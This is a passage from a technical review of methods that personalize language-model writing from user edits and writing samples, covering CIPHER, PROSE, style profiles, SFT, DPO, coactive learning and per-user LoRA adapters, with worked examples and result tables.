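On summaries, CIPHER achieved less than half of the possible reduction in editing, and Gao and colleagues read through its failures to find out why. The most common problem was in the first step after an edit, when the model had to infer a description of the user's preferences. Its descriptions were usually true but incomplete. It might write "concise" and miss that the user wanted short sentences, and it often failed to notice a switch to the second person, even when the edit made this obvious. It had particular trouble with subtle requirements such as parallel structure, an inquisitive tone or an invitation to reflect on one's own life.

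Merging the retrieved descriptions then removed some of what the model had found. When some contained "second-person narrative" and others only "narrative," the merged version often kept just "narrative." Retrieval caused fewer problems on summaries, because one irrelevant description among five rarely changed the result.

The prompts probably made the descriptions even vaguer. The inference prompt calls for the user's "generic preference" in a short phrase, with the instruction to "only recommend those preferences that are widely used." If "widely used" means common among writers, the instruction unintentionally discards the individual preferences a personal assistant needs. A model that followed it would report that the user likes clear writing and leave out that they replaced "cozy" with "comfortable." The phrase could also mean common in this user's own writing, but the model is given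 only one edit at that point, which isn't enough to show what is common for that user.

Some descriptions also contained lasting errors. For abstracts of scientific papers, the simulated user wanted something like a tweet, in simple English and with emojis. CIPHER had inferred the preference for emojis by round 20, but its description that round also wrongly listed bullet points as a preference, as did the descriptions sampled from rounds 111 and 193. This may be due to anchoring. If the description includes that preference, the draft will have bullet points, and a user who is busy fixing the tone may not remove them. The edited text then appears to support the mistake, and CIPHER has no separate step for checking and deleting individual parts of a description.

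### Testing a description before storing it

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz et al., 2025) presents PROSE, a method meant to make descriptions more precise. PROSE keeps CIPHER's retrieval and merging but adds two checks before it stores anything.

The language model first uses the description to write a text for a task that the user has also completed. It then compares its version with the user's and revises the description to reduce the difference. Its instructions are to make as few changes as possible and to avoid softening what the description already contains. The model then writes the text again from the revised description and repeats the comparison. The loop ends when the two texts match exactly, when the description stops changing, or after a set number of revisions, which was five in the experiments. Two texts will almost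 never match exactly, so the other two conditions must end most loops.

In one case from their logs, the true preference was a third-person text in the style of a tweet, with rhetorical questions and some words in capitals. The first description included the rhetorical questions and capitals, along with emojis and "emotional impact." Later revisions added hashtags, limited them to one or two, and finally recommended an ampersand to save space. After five revisions, the description listed most features of a tweet but still did not contain the word "tweet." The researchers repeatedly saw that the models had difficulty naming an overall form and approximated it with several smaller rules.

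Next, PROSE splits the descriptions from all these revisions into components, such as "use emojis" or "open without a greeting," and checks each component against the user's earlier texts. For each text, a language model assigns a score from −2, if the text strongly contradicts the component, to 2, if it strongly confirms it. With n earlier texts, the component's overall score is the average:

V = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

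PROSE drops the component if V falls below a threshold. Suppose PROSE has inferred "open without a greeting" from the email about the late report, and the user's three earlier emails score 2, 1 and −2. V is their average, 0.33. PROSE would drop the component at the threshold of 0.5 that the researchers used for GPT-4o, but keep it at the threshold of 0.25 that they used for their smallest model.

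This guards against overfitting, and the components it removed were often the right ones. It dropped "include personal details about characters," which fitted only one passage, and "be concise and direct," which was unrelated to the true preference. Occasionally it removed a useful component because one word was wrong. The rule "use rhetorical questions sparingly" failed because the user asked them often, so PROSE dropped a real habit from the description when it only needed to correct "sparingly."

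### Where PROSE's improvement came from

The researchers tested PROSE on PLUME, a benchmark they built with GPT-4o as the simulated user, and gave each method only five texts per user. A language model scored how well each output followed each part of the user's true preference, on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows averages over four assistant models. Its last column rescales each score so that 0% matches an assistant with no description of the preference and 100% matches one given the true preference.

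| Method | Score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| No description | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER, k = 1 | 0.14 | 40% |
| CIPHER's procedure with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 | 61% |
| PROSE without the check against earlier texts | 1.02 | 71% |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 73% |
| Earlier texts in the prompt, no description | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE and earlier texts together | 1.49 | 88% |
| True preference | 1.83 | 100% |

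Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report a 33% improvement over CIPHER, meaning the 33-point rise from 40% to 73% in the last column. Better prompts alone account for 21 of those points, since the third row uses CIPHER's procedure with one inference and no checking. The new steps contributed the other 12. The gain from better prompts fits the suspicion that CIPHER's prompts held it back. With GPT-4o, CIPHER's merged descriptions averaged about 56 characters, less than half the length of the true preferences, so they could hardly have covered all four components. PROSE's descriptions averaged between about 450 and 530 characters.

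Removing parts of PROSE one at a time shows how much each contributed. A version that described the user's text without comparing it to a draft from the assistant scored 58%. Adding that comparison raised the score by 3.8 points, allowing several revisions added another 7.8, and writing a new draft after each revision added 3.2. The check against earlier texts added only 1.7 points. The researchers suggest that this understates its value, since a superfluous rule such as "be concise" often describes what the model would do anyway, and a rule that fits only one passage rarely affects another. The judge also scored only the qualities the user wanted, so unwanted extras would hardly have affected the score.

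PROSE used about six times as many tokens as the simpler procedure with the same prompts. Its performance also depended on the order of the components in its descriptions, falling by an average of 11% when the researchers sorted them by length instead of keeping the model's order. This is a small problem for letting users correct their own descriptions, because a person who rewrites one will probably reorder it too.

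### From the user's own writing back to edits

In PROSE's main tests, which use PLUME, the simulated user writes each summary or email from scratch instead of editing the assistant's, and PROSE compares the two texts. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues chose this to avoid anchoring. In their example, an assistant summarized an article about hot dogs as questions and answers, wrongly treating that format as the user's preference. The simulated user, whose true preference was a style for young children, edited the summary to make the language childlike but kept the questions. When it wrote its own summary of the article, it used no questions.

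PROSE can be applied to edits by using the edited text as its target. But Baumler and colleagues found that an edited text can still be closer to the machine's style than to the user's. In that case, repeatedly revising the description would make it an increasingly exact account of the assistant's habits. If the user left a draft unedited, PROSE would have nothing to correct.

The check against earlier texts has a related weakness. Suppose the assistant wrongly infers that the user likes a question-and-answer format and writes three drafts that way, and the user leaves the format in place each time. All three edited texts would confirm the rule. It would be safer to score rules learned from edits against the passages the user changed, or against texts they wrote without help.

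In a secondary test, the researchers ran PROSE in Gao's edit-based setting and gave every method the source of each document so that retrieval could not affect the result. On summaries, the average edit distance was 108 tokens without learning, 34 with the better version of CIPHER and 9 with PROSE. The standard errors were large, about 20 tokens for CIPHER and 9 for PROSE, so the advantage is likely but not certain. On emails, the average was 14 tokens with PROSE and 12 and 13 with the two versions of CIPHER, effectively a tie. More careful inference seems to help with edits too, at least when the preferences are elaborate, but the 33% figure is for learning from the user's own writing.

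The same test gives another reason to doubt the accuracy measure. PROSE's email descriptions counted as accurate only 1% of the time, compared with 25% for an empty description, even though PROSE reduced editing from 48 tokens to 14.

### Descriptions compared with examples

The simplest alternative to describing a user's taste is to show the model examples of the user's writing. This beat PROSE by 11 points on average across the four models in the table above, but the gap depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest, did far better with examples. A weak model can copy a pattern that it could not describe. With GPT-4o, the two methods scored about the same, at 1.32 for examples and 1.35 for PROSE.

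Examples and descriptions also suited different preferences. Examples worked best when the preference had a strong visible form that the models found hard to name, such as that of a tweet. PROSE did better when tone mattered, as in an email that had to be sharply critical. Using both with GPT-4o gave a gain of almost 9 points over examples alone, which the paper reports as "up to 9%". The average gain across all four models was about 4 points. Sixteen people who compared outputs preferred the combination to examples alone 69.4% of the time. One advantage of using only a PROSE description is that it takes up about a tenth as much of the prompt as the examples.

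With edits, the order reverses, and descriptions work better than examples. Examples barely reduced editing of emails in Gao's experiment, and in the later test they reduced editing of summaries only from 108 tokens to 104. This may be because an edited text is a poor example, whereas a description can focus on what the user changed. Poor retrieval might explain why examples failed on Gao's emails, where the prompt probably mixed several styles, but it cannot explain the later test, in which every method was given the source.

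*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), however, found that two methods generally did about equally well. One put five past drafts and edits in the prompt, and the other used a running description of the user's preferences, which the model updated after every edit. The examples did worse than the description for an audience of high school students. GPT-4o played the users, each of whom wrote for one audience throughout, so the assistant had only one style to learn. Both methods improved on the untrained assistant after a single edit, then made no further progress over 20 articles.

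Gröner and Chiou then repeated the experiment with 30 people, who each revised ten summaries for either children or busy managers. Only the running description led to drafts that needed less revision by the end, but just eight people used it, and all of them seemed to have settled for cutting sentences with hardly any rewording. Gröner and Chiou saw signs of fatigue and hesitated to call either method better.

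In one of their failures, the model correctly inferred that the user had "shortened the summary significantly," but later summaries were no shorter. The description didn't include a length, so the next draft had no target to meet. The same problem arises with the user who cut a 12-word message to four words, because "prefers shorter messages" could justify a message of ten words or one of three. A program can count the words in both versions and add the counts to the description, which takes almost no computation and doesn't rely on the language model's judgment. Even then, as the earlier calculation about sentence length showed, the edited length may be only part of the way to what the user wants.

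### Profiles with a fixed set of questions

A free-form description contains only what the model picks out. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model a form to complete. The form, StylePrism, lists 28 aspects of style in seven categories, from word choice and sentence structure to tone and layout. For each aspect, the model describes the writer's pattern and quotes phrases as evidence. For 22 of them, it also lists what the writer avoids. Some entries require a number, such as average words per sentence. If the samples show no pattern for an aspect, the model must write that it is not observable.

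The form would have prevented some of CIPHER's omissions, because a model that has to describe sentence length cannot just write "concise." The quotations also make a description easier for users to dispute, because they may be unsure what "moderately formal" means but can tell whether a phrase is typical of them.

In SP-Refine, a language model writes a first draft from four of the user's past texts without using the profile. The model then revises the draft to fit the profile and scores it from 1 to 5 on each of five aspects of style. In a second revision, it works on the lowest-scoring aspects first and leaves alone any that scored 4 or 5. The researchers tested this on abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts by real people, with three language models. Their main measures counted how much wording the output shared with the person's own text. A baseline received the same four texts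 with a brief instruction such as "Following the given patterns." SP-Refine did better in 25 of 27 comparisons, by 10.2% on average.

The profile accounts for only part of SP-Refine's improvement. When the model wrote from the profile alone, without the past texts, it did worse in all 27 comparisons than both SP-Refine and SP-Infer, which gives the model the past texts in a single call and tells it to identify the author's style silently before writing. SP-Infer came close to SP-Refine. For product reviews with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the overlap scores was 0.211 for the baseline, 0.291 for SP-Infer and 0.281 for SP-Refine. As with PROSE, a more careful prompt produced much of the improvement. The written profile helped mainly where the first draft had broken the user's formatting habits.

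Patel and colleagues found that descriptions could not replace past texts even with newer models, so model strength alone may not explain PROSE's success with GPT-4o. The difference may lie in what the models had to imitate. The simulated users in PLUME wrote to satisfy a list of four phrases, so a perfect description existed, whereas the people who wrote the Reddit posts followed no such list. Measuring overlap with a person's actual wording also favors examples to some extent, because past texts can supply matching content and vocabulary.

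Real writers did not always keep to their profiles either. One profile, based on four abstracts, correctly predicted the author's order of argument, average sentence length (24 words, against 25.5 in the next abstract) and even the phrase "is carried out using." It also listed personal pronouns as something the author avoided, but the next abstract contained "we propose." A music reviewer kept the same sign-off but dropped the star rating that the profile had listed as a trademark. Four texts can show a writer's habits but are weak evidence that the writer never does something, so the entries on what to avoid are especially prone to overfitting.

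SP-Refine uses the user's finished texts, and nobody has shown that it works with edits. Because it requires quotations, a model working from edits might quote the assistant's phrases as evidence of the user's style. An obvious precaution would be to allow quotations only of words that the user added or deleted. Most edits would then leave much of the form blank, but that would accurately reflect how little one edit reveals.

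### What a description leaves out

It is easier to name a feature in a description than to specify how much of it a person wants. In PROSE's logs, the model tried to express degree by changing "rhetorical questions" to "rhetorical questions strategically" in one case and specifying "frequent" ones in another. PROSE then prompted the model to "heavily emphasize" the preferences when writing. A person who makes one dry joke in every third email could therefore easily receive a joke in every draft.

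Rhythm is even harder to describe. Two writers can both average 15 words a sentence, one by alternating between 3 words and 27 and the other by staying close to 15. A profile that records only the average describes them identically. Adding that the first writer varies sentence length still leaves out where the short sentences should go, which the writer might not be able to explain either. A program can easily find some habits that users could never name, such as omitting the space after every comma, but other habits depend on so many small choices that any short summary leaves out most of them.

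Sawant (2026) tried to measure this loss in *PersonalBench*. A language model wrote posts in the style of 50 bloggers, given a written profile of the blogger, five of their posts, or neither. Sawant compared the generated posts with the bloggers' real posts using LUAR, a model trained to recognize whether two texts share an author. Real posts by the same person had an average similarity of 0.756, and real posts by different people 0.626. The generated posts scored 0.502 with a profile, 0.508 with sample posts and 0.484 with neither, so by this measure they were less similar to the target blogger's posts than another person's real posts were, on average.

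The profiles did affect the posts. A second language model checked the posts for five traits it had identified in each blogger's writing, and found 54% of them in posts written from a profile and 38% in posts written without one. But it found only 43% in the blogger's own posts. Sawant argues that the check is circular, because it rewards the kind of trait that language models tend to put into profiles. The traits were also unstable. When the second model extracted them three times for each of ten bloggers, two lists for the same blogger shared only about two of their five traits, although some of the difference may have been in the wording.

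The low similarity scores cast doubt on the idea that showing the model real posts would supply the rhythm that a profile omits, since both did equally badly. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), a study of everyday authors, likewise found that models given samples of someone's writing still imitate that person's implicit style poorly. Sawant suspects that the model's default style is too strong for any prompt to override, and that matching a user's style would require changing the model's weights. The similarity scores do not show that users would be dissatisfied, though, since LUAR, like the embeddings that Baumler and colleagues used, may respond to features that nobody cares about. The scores are also based on bloggers who wrote between 1999 and 2004, and mostly on posts generated by one mid-sized model.

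## Training a model on the edits

If Sawant is right that prompts are not enough, learning a user's style requires changing the model's weights. Misra and colleagues identified three uses of an edit, and each needs different data. For the email about the late report, imitation needs only the edited text, "The report is late." Preference learning needs that sentence and the 12-word draft, with the user's version ranked higher. Cost learning needs the draft and its cost, which is 8 because the user deleted eight words.

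### Three ways to learn from the same edit

Each method treats the language model as a *policy*, written π, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible text y in the context x. The training data are n past interactions, each with a context xᵢ, a draft yᵢ and an edit y′ᵢ.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) makes the edited texts more probable. It looks for the policy with the highest value of

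(1/n) Σ log π(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms. If the model gives each word of "The report is late" a probability of 0.5, the sentence has a log-probability of −2.77. If training raises each probability to 0.8, the log-probability rises to −0.89. The draft does not appear in this formula, so SFT gives the words the user left alone the same weight as the words they wrote. It also gives private facts that weight, which is how the models that Jeong and colleagues trained on raw edits learned to invent content.

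*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) also uses the draft. It maximizes

(1/n) Σ log σ(β [log (π(y′ᵢ | xᵢ) / π_ref(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)) − log (π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ | xᵢ))])

Here π_ref is the *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the model that wrote the drafts. Each log-ratio measures how much more or less likely a text has become since training began. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns β times the difference between the two log-ratios into a probability, as the Bradley–Terry formula does with the difference between two rewards, so β times a log-ratio acts as a reward. With a smaller β, the policy has to move further from the reference to produce the same difference in reward.

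Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the edit has a log-ratio of +2 and the draft has a log-ratio of −1. The edit is then 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, and the draft 0.37 times as likely. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying it by β gives 0.3. The policy's probability that the user prefers the edit is therefore σ(0.3), or 0.57. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios were 0, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. The next step pushes the edit's log-probability up and the draft's down, each with a weight of β × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.043. If the difference had already reached 30, the probability would be 0.95 and the weight only 0.005, so pairs with a large positive difference have little further influence on training.

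The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 for the edit and −4 for the draft would give the same loss of 0.55, although the policy would have become less likely to write either text. The lost probability would have gone to other texts, which the user has never seen.

The cost method uses reinforcement learning, which needs a score for new drafts as well as old ones. It therefore begins by training a model f to predict edit distance, choosing the f that minimizes

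(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ, yᵢ) − cᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the distance between draft and edit. If f predicts 5 for the draft that cost 8, the squared error is 9. The method then trains the policy to write drafts with a low predicted cost, adding a penalty of β log (π / π_ref) to keep it close to the reference. A policy trained this way will seek out drafts whose cost f underestimates. To prevent this, Misra and colleagues consider every cost function that fits the data about as well as f does, and score each draft by the highest cost that any of them predicts.

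The cost method keeps the least information about the edit. If the user changes "cozy" to "comfortable", it records an edit cost of 1 but not which words changed. SFT treats an unedited draft as a text to imitate, and the cost method treats it as an example of a perfect score. In DPO, the two log-ratios for an unedited draft are identical and cancel, so the policy learns nothing from it. This is an advantage if the user often sends drafts that they barely read.

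### Coactive learning

The idea that a user's correction is an improvement but not necessarily the best possible answer is older than large language models. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) formalized it mathematically. In each round, a program presents an object, such as a ranked list of search results, and the user returns a somewhat better one. Another of the paper's examples is a person correcting a machine translation.

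They assume that the user's personal reward is linear, U(x, y) = w* · φ(x, y). The vector φ lists measurable features of the text, and w* holds the weight that the user gives to each feature. The program doesn't know w*. It keeps its own estimate w, presents the text that scores highest under it, and after each correction updates it by the difference in features:

w ← w + φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y)

For example, a model could use two features, the length of a text in tens of words and whether it opens by announcing its subject (1 if it does, 0 if not). The draft about the late report has features (1.2, 1) and the edit has (0.4, 0). If w starts at (0, 0), the update changes it to (−0.8, −1), which favors shorter texts and penalizes those that open by announcing their subject.

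For the message about the Thursday report, this reward gives −2.6 to the 20-word version with the announcing opening and −0.96 to "The report will arrive on Thursday because finance sent the figures late." It gives −0.48 to "Thursday for the report. Finance again," so the program presents that version. A user whose only objection is to announcing openings would expand it to the 12-word version, which moves w to (−0.2, −1). After one more correction of the same size, w is (0.4, −1), and the program chooses the 12-word version. The changes in length have offset one another, but the later edits have left the weight on the opening unchanged. CIPHER had to choose one explanation for the first edit, whereas the linear reward included both until later edits distinguished between them.

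A linear reward can only represent preferences that its features capture, though. After the first edit, a blank email would have scored 0, higher than any of the real emails, and with the final weights a longer message always scores higher than a shorter one. To represent a preference for about 12 words, the reward needs a feature such as the distance from 12.

The main result of the paper concerns users who edit only partway. Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback *α-informative* if the user's correction gains at least a share α of what the best possible text y* would have gained:

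U(x, y′) − U(x, y) ≥ α [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)] − ξ

This α resembles the one in the earlier calculation about sentence length, except that it measures a share of the reward instead of a share of the distance in words. The term ξ allows for lapses, including corrections that make the text worse. The average *regret*, meaning the average amount by which the presented texts fall short of the best ones, is then at most

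(1 / αT) Σ ξₜ + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

after T rounds, where R is the greatest length that a feature vector can have. If there are no lapses, four times as many rounds halve the bound. A user who covers only 40% of the distance makes it 2.5 times as large as a user who corrects everything, but it still shrinks toward zero. The program does not need to know α.

The proof starts from the fact that the program always presents the text that scores highest under w. No correction can therefore score higher under the current w, which limits the length of w to 2R√T after T updates. But every correction that the user considers an improvement moves w further in the direction of w*. The total improvement over all corrections equals w · w*, so it is at most 2R√T‖w*‖. If the program kept presenting poor texts, the user's improvements would soon exceed this limit.

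In simulations with web-search rankings, users with α = 0.1 caused more regret than users with α = 1, but the difference was much smaller than the factor of ten that the bound allows. Shivaswamy and Joachims tested only rankings and movie recommendations, where a program can score every option, which is impossible for emails because there are too many possible ones.

In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to language models. Their algorithm, CoRLL, samples several texts, presents the one with the highest implied reward, and trains on that draft and the user's edit with DPO. They generalized the regret bound to nonlinear rewards and report that CoRLL learned faster than training on ordinary comparisons in all three tasks, even when the feedback was weak or noisy. They argue that a user's edit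 can introduce a text the model would hardly ever have written, whereas in an ordinary comparison both texts come from the model, which has to find better ones by chance. The tasks were writing positive film reviews, summarizing posts and being a helpful and harmless assistant, so the experiments concern shared standards of quality more than any one person's taste.

### Which users suit which method

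Tucker and colleagues had already proved their bound, but Misra and colleagues overlook it and write that they know of no earlier theory of learning from edits. Misra and colleagues' contribution is to compare the three training methods under two assumptions about the probability q(y′ | x, y) that a user turns the draft y into y′.

They call one of these assumptions the *balance equation*:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

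Here π* is the policy that best balances low editing cost against staying close to the reference policy. Suppose π* is nine times as likely to write "The report is late" as the 12-word version. The condition then requires that a user who receives the long version be nine times as likely to cut it down to the short one as a user who receives the short version is to expand it into the long one. When this condition holds, edit pairs follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the negative of the editing cost as the reward, which justifies training on them with DPO.

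Anchoring alone does not violate the balance equation. A user who leaves most drafts as they are makes both kinds of change less often, and the ratio can stay the same. Edits that the user forgets to make are a bigger problem. Suppose a user likes to ask about the recipient's family, but remembers to add the question to only 2% of the drafts that lack it, and cuts it from 5% of the drafts that contain it when rushed. The balance equation would wrongly imply that this user prefers emails without the question by five to two.

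The second assumption is that the user has at least a small probability γ of turning any draft into the single best text. This fits poorly for users who always send an acceptable draft unchanged, even when it could be better, because γ would be zero for them.

If both assumptions hold, editing brings the distribution of texts closer to the ideal one. Misra and colleagues measure the gap by *total variation distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no text in common. Editing multiplies this distance by at most 1 − γ. If the drafts start at a distance of 0.8, the edited texts are at most 0.4 from the ideal when γ is 0.5, but may be as far as 0.76 when γ is 0.05.

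Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate the edited texts, so its error has two parts. One part comes from limited data and shrinks as the number of edits grows. The other is the remaining gap between the edited texts and what the users wanted, which more data from the same drafts cannot remove. SFT therefore suits people who revise a text until it is right.

DPO has no such remainder. It only requires knowing which of two texts is better, so many small improvements can eventually lead to the ideal policy. But the pairs must cover the kinds of text that the trained policy might write. If every draft in the data is formal, the edits show how the user ranks formal texts but reveal little about how they would rank a joke. The poorer the coverage, the more pairs DPO needs. DPO suits users who only partly correct their drafts, as long as those drafts are varied enough or the new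 policy stays close to the old one.

The theorem for the cost method uses neither assumption about the user. It requires that the old model sometimes wrote the kind of draft the ideal policy would write, and that the true cost function comes from a simple family. For example, a function that adds one token for each word over ten and eight for an announcing opening would be simple. If the cost instead depended on thousands of interacting features, the method would need far more edits to predict the cost of a new draft. The method also aims only to reduce edit distance, so it can't distinguish a quick deletion from a hard rewrite with the same edit distance.

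These theorems describe how data requirements grow, but developers cannot use them to estimate how many edits they will need, because the bounds contain quantities that nobody can measure for a large language model.

With SFT, the assistant can also reduce the remainder by training on the edits, writing new drafts with the trained model, collecting edits to those and training again. With γ at 0.5, each cycle at least halves the distance, apart from the error due to limited data. The sentence length in the earlier example would similarly fall from 24 words to 20, then to 17.6, and continue toward the user's ideal of 14. However, in the version Misra and colleagues analyze, each cycle needs about four times as many edits as the one before when γ is 0.5. The user also has to keep editing as the drafts improve, which people tend to stop doing.

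### Combining the methods

A developer rarely knows how thoroughly a user will edit, so Misra and colleagues propose two ways to combine the methods. *Early ensembling* trains one model on the DPO objective plus λ times the SFT objective. The SFT term encourages the model to keep the edited text likely, which DPO alone does not guarantee.

*Late ensembling* trains several policies separately and lets the user's edits choose among them. It uses a *bandit algorithm*, a procedure for choosing repeatedly between options whose average results are unknown. After trying each policy once, the algorithm computes for each of them

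average cost so far − κ √(log t / N)

and uses the policy with the lowest value. Here t is the number of the round, N is the number of drafts that the policy has written, and κ sets how much the algorithm explores. Misra and colleagues set κ to 150, roughly the average editing cost of the untrained model, without tuning it. Suppose that after 100 rounds policy A has written 80 drafts at an average cost of 60 tokens, and policy B has written 20 at an average of 100. The algorithm subtracts 36 from A's average and 72 from B's, giving 24 and 28, so it uses A again. As A writes more drafts, its discount shrinks, and within about 20 rounds the algorithm gives B another try in case its first drafts were unlucky.

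Late ensembling only has to find the best of three policies, so it needs far fewer edits than training does. It changes no weights while the user is working, and a company could train the policies in advance on other people's edits. If one policy is better than the rest throughout, the user would be better off with that policy alone, because every trial of the others means more editing.

### The experiment with strong and weak users

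To test the theory, Misra and colleagues adapted the summary and email tasks from Gao's experiments. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, wrote the drafts, and the larger Qwen3 32B simulated the user. A *strong user* revised each draft to satisfy every part of the latent preference. A *weak user* satisfied only some parts, chosen at random each time, so it might shorten a summary but leave it in the third person. The same ideal text would satisfy both. The researchers collected 20,000 summary edits and 10,000 email edits for each kind of user.

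The trained models then wrote 200 texts for a strong user, regardless of which kind of user had supplied the training data. The table shows the edit distance divided by the number of tokens in the draft, averaged over three runs. The worst gap is the furthest a method fell behind the best one in any of the four settings.

| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits | Worst gap |
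|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 | 0.736 |
| SFT | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 | 0.577 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.870 |
| Early ensembling | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 | 0.161 |
| Late ensembling | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 | 0.159 |

The SFT results fit the theory. On summaries, SFT on the strong user's edits reduced editing by 43%, while SFT on the weak user's edits reduced it by less than 2%. DPO beat SFT in both settings with weak edits, as the theory would suggest, although on summaries the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

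With strong edits, SFT should have had the advantage, but DPO did better on emails. On summaries, DPO did worse than the untrained model and worse than it had with the weak user's less thorough edits, which the theorem does not predict. Training problems may be part of the reason. Models trained with DPO and early ensembling tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, even after the researchers tried various settings, so the researchers cut off repetitive passages in every method's output before scoring it.

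Early ensembling did much better on summaries than SFT or DPO alone. When it failed, it sometimes used a style that the user wanted for a different kind of document. For instance, it summarized a scientific paper as questions and answers when the user wanted foreshadowing and emojis. CIPHER had to match styles to documents through retrieval, and training evidently didn't solve that problem completely either.

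Misra and colleagues emphasize that late ensembling has the smallest worst gap, but its 0.159 (standard deviation 0.04) is practically equal to early ensembling's 0.161 (standard deviation 0.01). These figures seem to be averages of the worst gap in each run, which penalizes a method whose results vary. The averages in the table give worst gaps of 0.084 for late ensembling and 0.150 for early ensembling, a clearer advantage for late ensembling. However, its results varied a great deal, and on emails with strong edits it scored 0.420, worse than any of the three policies it was choosing from, which can happen only by chance. Early ensembling had the lower average in three of the four settings. Either combination looks safer than SFT or DPO alone, but three runs are too few to choose between the two combinations.

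In another test, Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the user. The worst gaps for late and early ensembling were again close, at 0.086 and 0.096. The new user had the same list of preferences, so this shows that the training tolerated a different way of editing, but it doesn't test different preferences. Late ensembling was not the best method in any of the eight settings across the two tests, so its advantage is that it reduces the risk of choosing a method that does badly.

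The researchers did not run the cost method, citing the difficulty of implementing it. Computing the pessimistic cost is impractical for most models. The claim that cost learning works best when the cost function is simple is therefore supported by a proof but not by an experiment. They also did not compare training against using a written description of the user's preferences, so their results don't show whether changing the weights is worth the effort.

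### How many edits one person can supply

A person who edits ten emails every working day would need about four years to produce 10,000 edits, and about eight to match the 20,000 summaries. Their taste and job might well change in that time. The theory applies to individuals as well as groups, but the experiment used an amount of data that only a group of users could supply. The most natural application would be at a company whose staff share a house style.

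The simulated edits were also cleaner than real ones. Jeong and colleagues criticize Gao's simulation, which Misra and colleagues adapted, for not drawing on how real people edit. The weak user is more realistic because it leaves work undone, but it chooses what to ignore at random, so every part of the preference eventually appears in the training data. A real person who overlooks omissions, or who never reads as far as the end, would leave the same faults in place every time, and some parts of their preference would never appear in the data.

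### A small adapter trained on the user's own writing

Another way to get enough data is to generate the drafts. *Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) describes InMyStyle, a program that trains on text the user wrote without help. Other language models paraphrase each of the user's paragraphs. InMyStyle treats the paraphrase as the draft and the original paragraph as the edit, and learns to turn the draft into the edit. The result is a rewriting tool meant to make finished machine-written text sound like the user.

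This reversal avoids anchoring, since the target contains no wording that the user merely tolerated. In Misra and colleagues' terms, it resembles having a user who fully edits every draft, which is the case that suits SFT. However, InMyStyle learns from how a person writes, which may differ from what they want an assistant to write.

InMyStyle leaves the original model frozen and trains an adapter by *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). For each weight matrix W, it computes

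W′ = W + (α/r) BA

where B and A are two thin matrices, r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α here scales the update. Chakravorty used r = 8. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the adapter then needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million. A computer can therefore store a separate adapter for every user and load the right one when needed.

The training data came from about 36 scientific papers that one researcher wrote or co-wrote. After removing tables, formulas and damaged text, InMyStyle kept 487 paragraphs. Three small models from different families each paraphrased every paragraph, giving 1,461 pairs. Using several models makes the adapter less likely to learn one model's quirks. InMyStyle also made some paraphrases more typical of machine writing, for example by changing "use" to "utilize," and added small errors to others.

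The SFT loss is computed only on the user's words, so the model takes the paraphrase as input but does not learn to produce text like it. All three versions of each paragraph went into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the adapter could have memorized a paragraph in training and reproduced it in the test.

The system was designed largely around privacy, so the papers, the paraphrasing models and the adapter all stay on the user's machine. On a single laptop graphics processor, training took from 10 minutes for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 68 minutes for one with 7 billion. When rewriting, the program receives only the paragraph, without instructions or samples of the user's style.

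The main score, a weighted average of five automatic measures on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.689 to 0.695 across four model sizes and two ways of generating text. Chakravorty concludes that small models are enough for this task. But the score is not very demanding, because a program that returned its input unchanged would get full marks for preserving content and middling marks for two measures of improvement, which together already contribute 0.35.

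The measures of personal style are less encouraging. A classifier trained to distinguish the researcher's paragraphs from the paraphrases gave the rewritten texts a 51% to 53% probability of being the researcher's, barely enough to classify them as human. Even a high probability would have been ambiguous, because the classifier was not trained to distinguish the researcher from other people and could have been detecting human writing in general. A second measure, which compared features such as sentence length and comma use, showed almost no movement toward the researcher's style, but it was faulty because it depended mostly on paragraph length, which the rewriting hardly changed.

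Five commercial language models also rated texts from 0 for completely human to 10 for completely machine-made. On average, the researcher's paragraphs scored 3.5, the paraphrases 6.9 and the rewritten versions 5.3. The rewrites from larger models scored lower, with averages falling from 6.2 for the smallest model to 4.5 for the largest. But the texts came from only eight original paragraphs, the five raters' scores differed widely, and no people rated the texts. Chakravorty finds better evidence that the trained models removed signs of machine writing than that they recovered a person's style. The study did not test the models without an adapter or with a few sample paragraphs in the prompt, so even the removal of machine phrases may be partly due to the original model.

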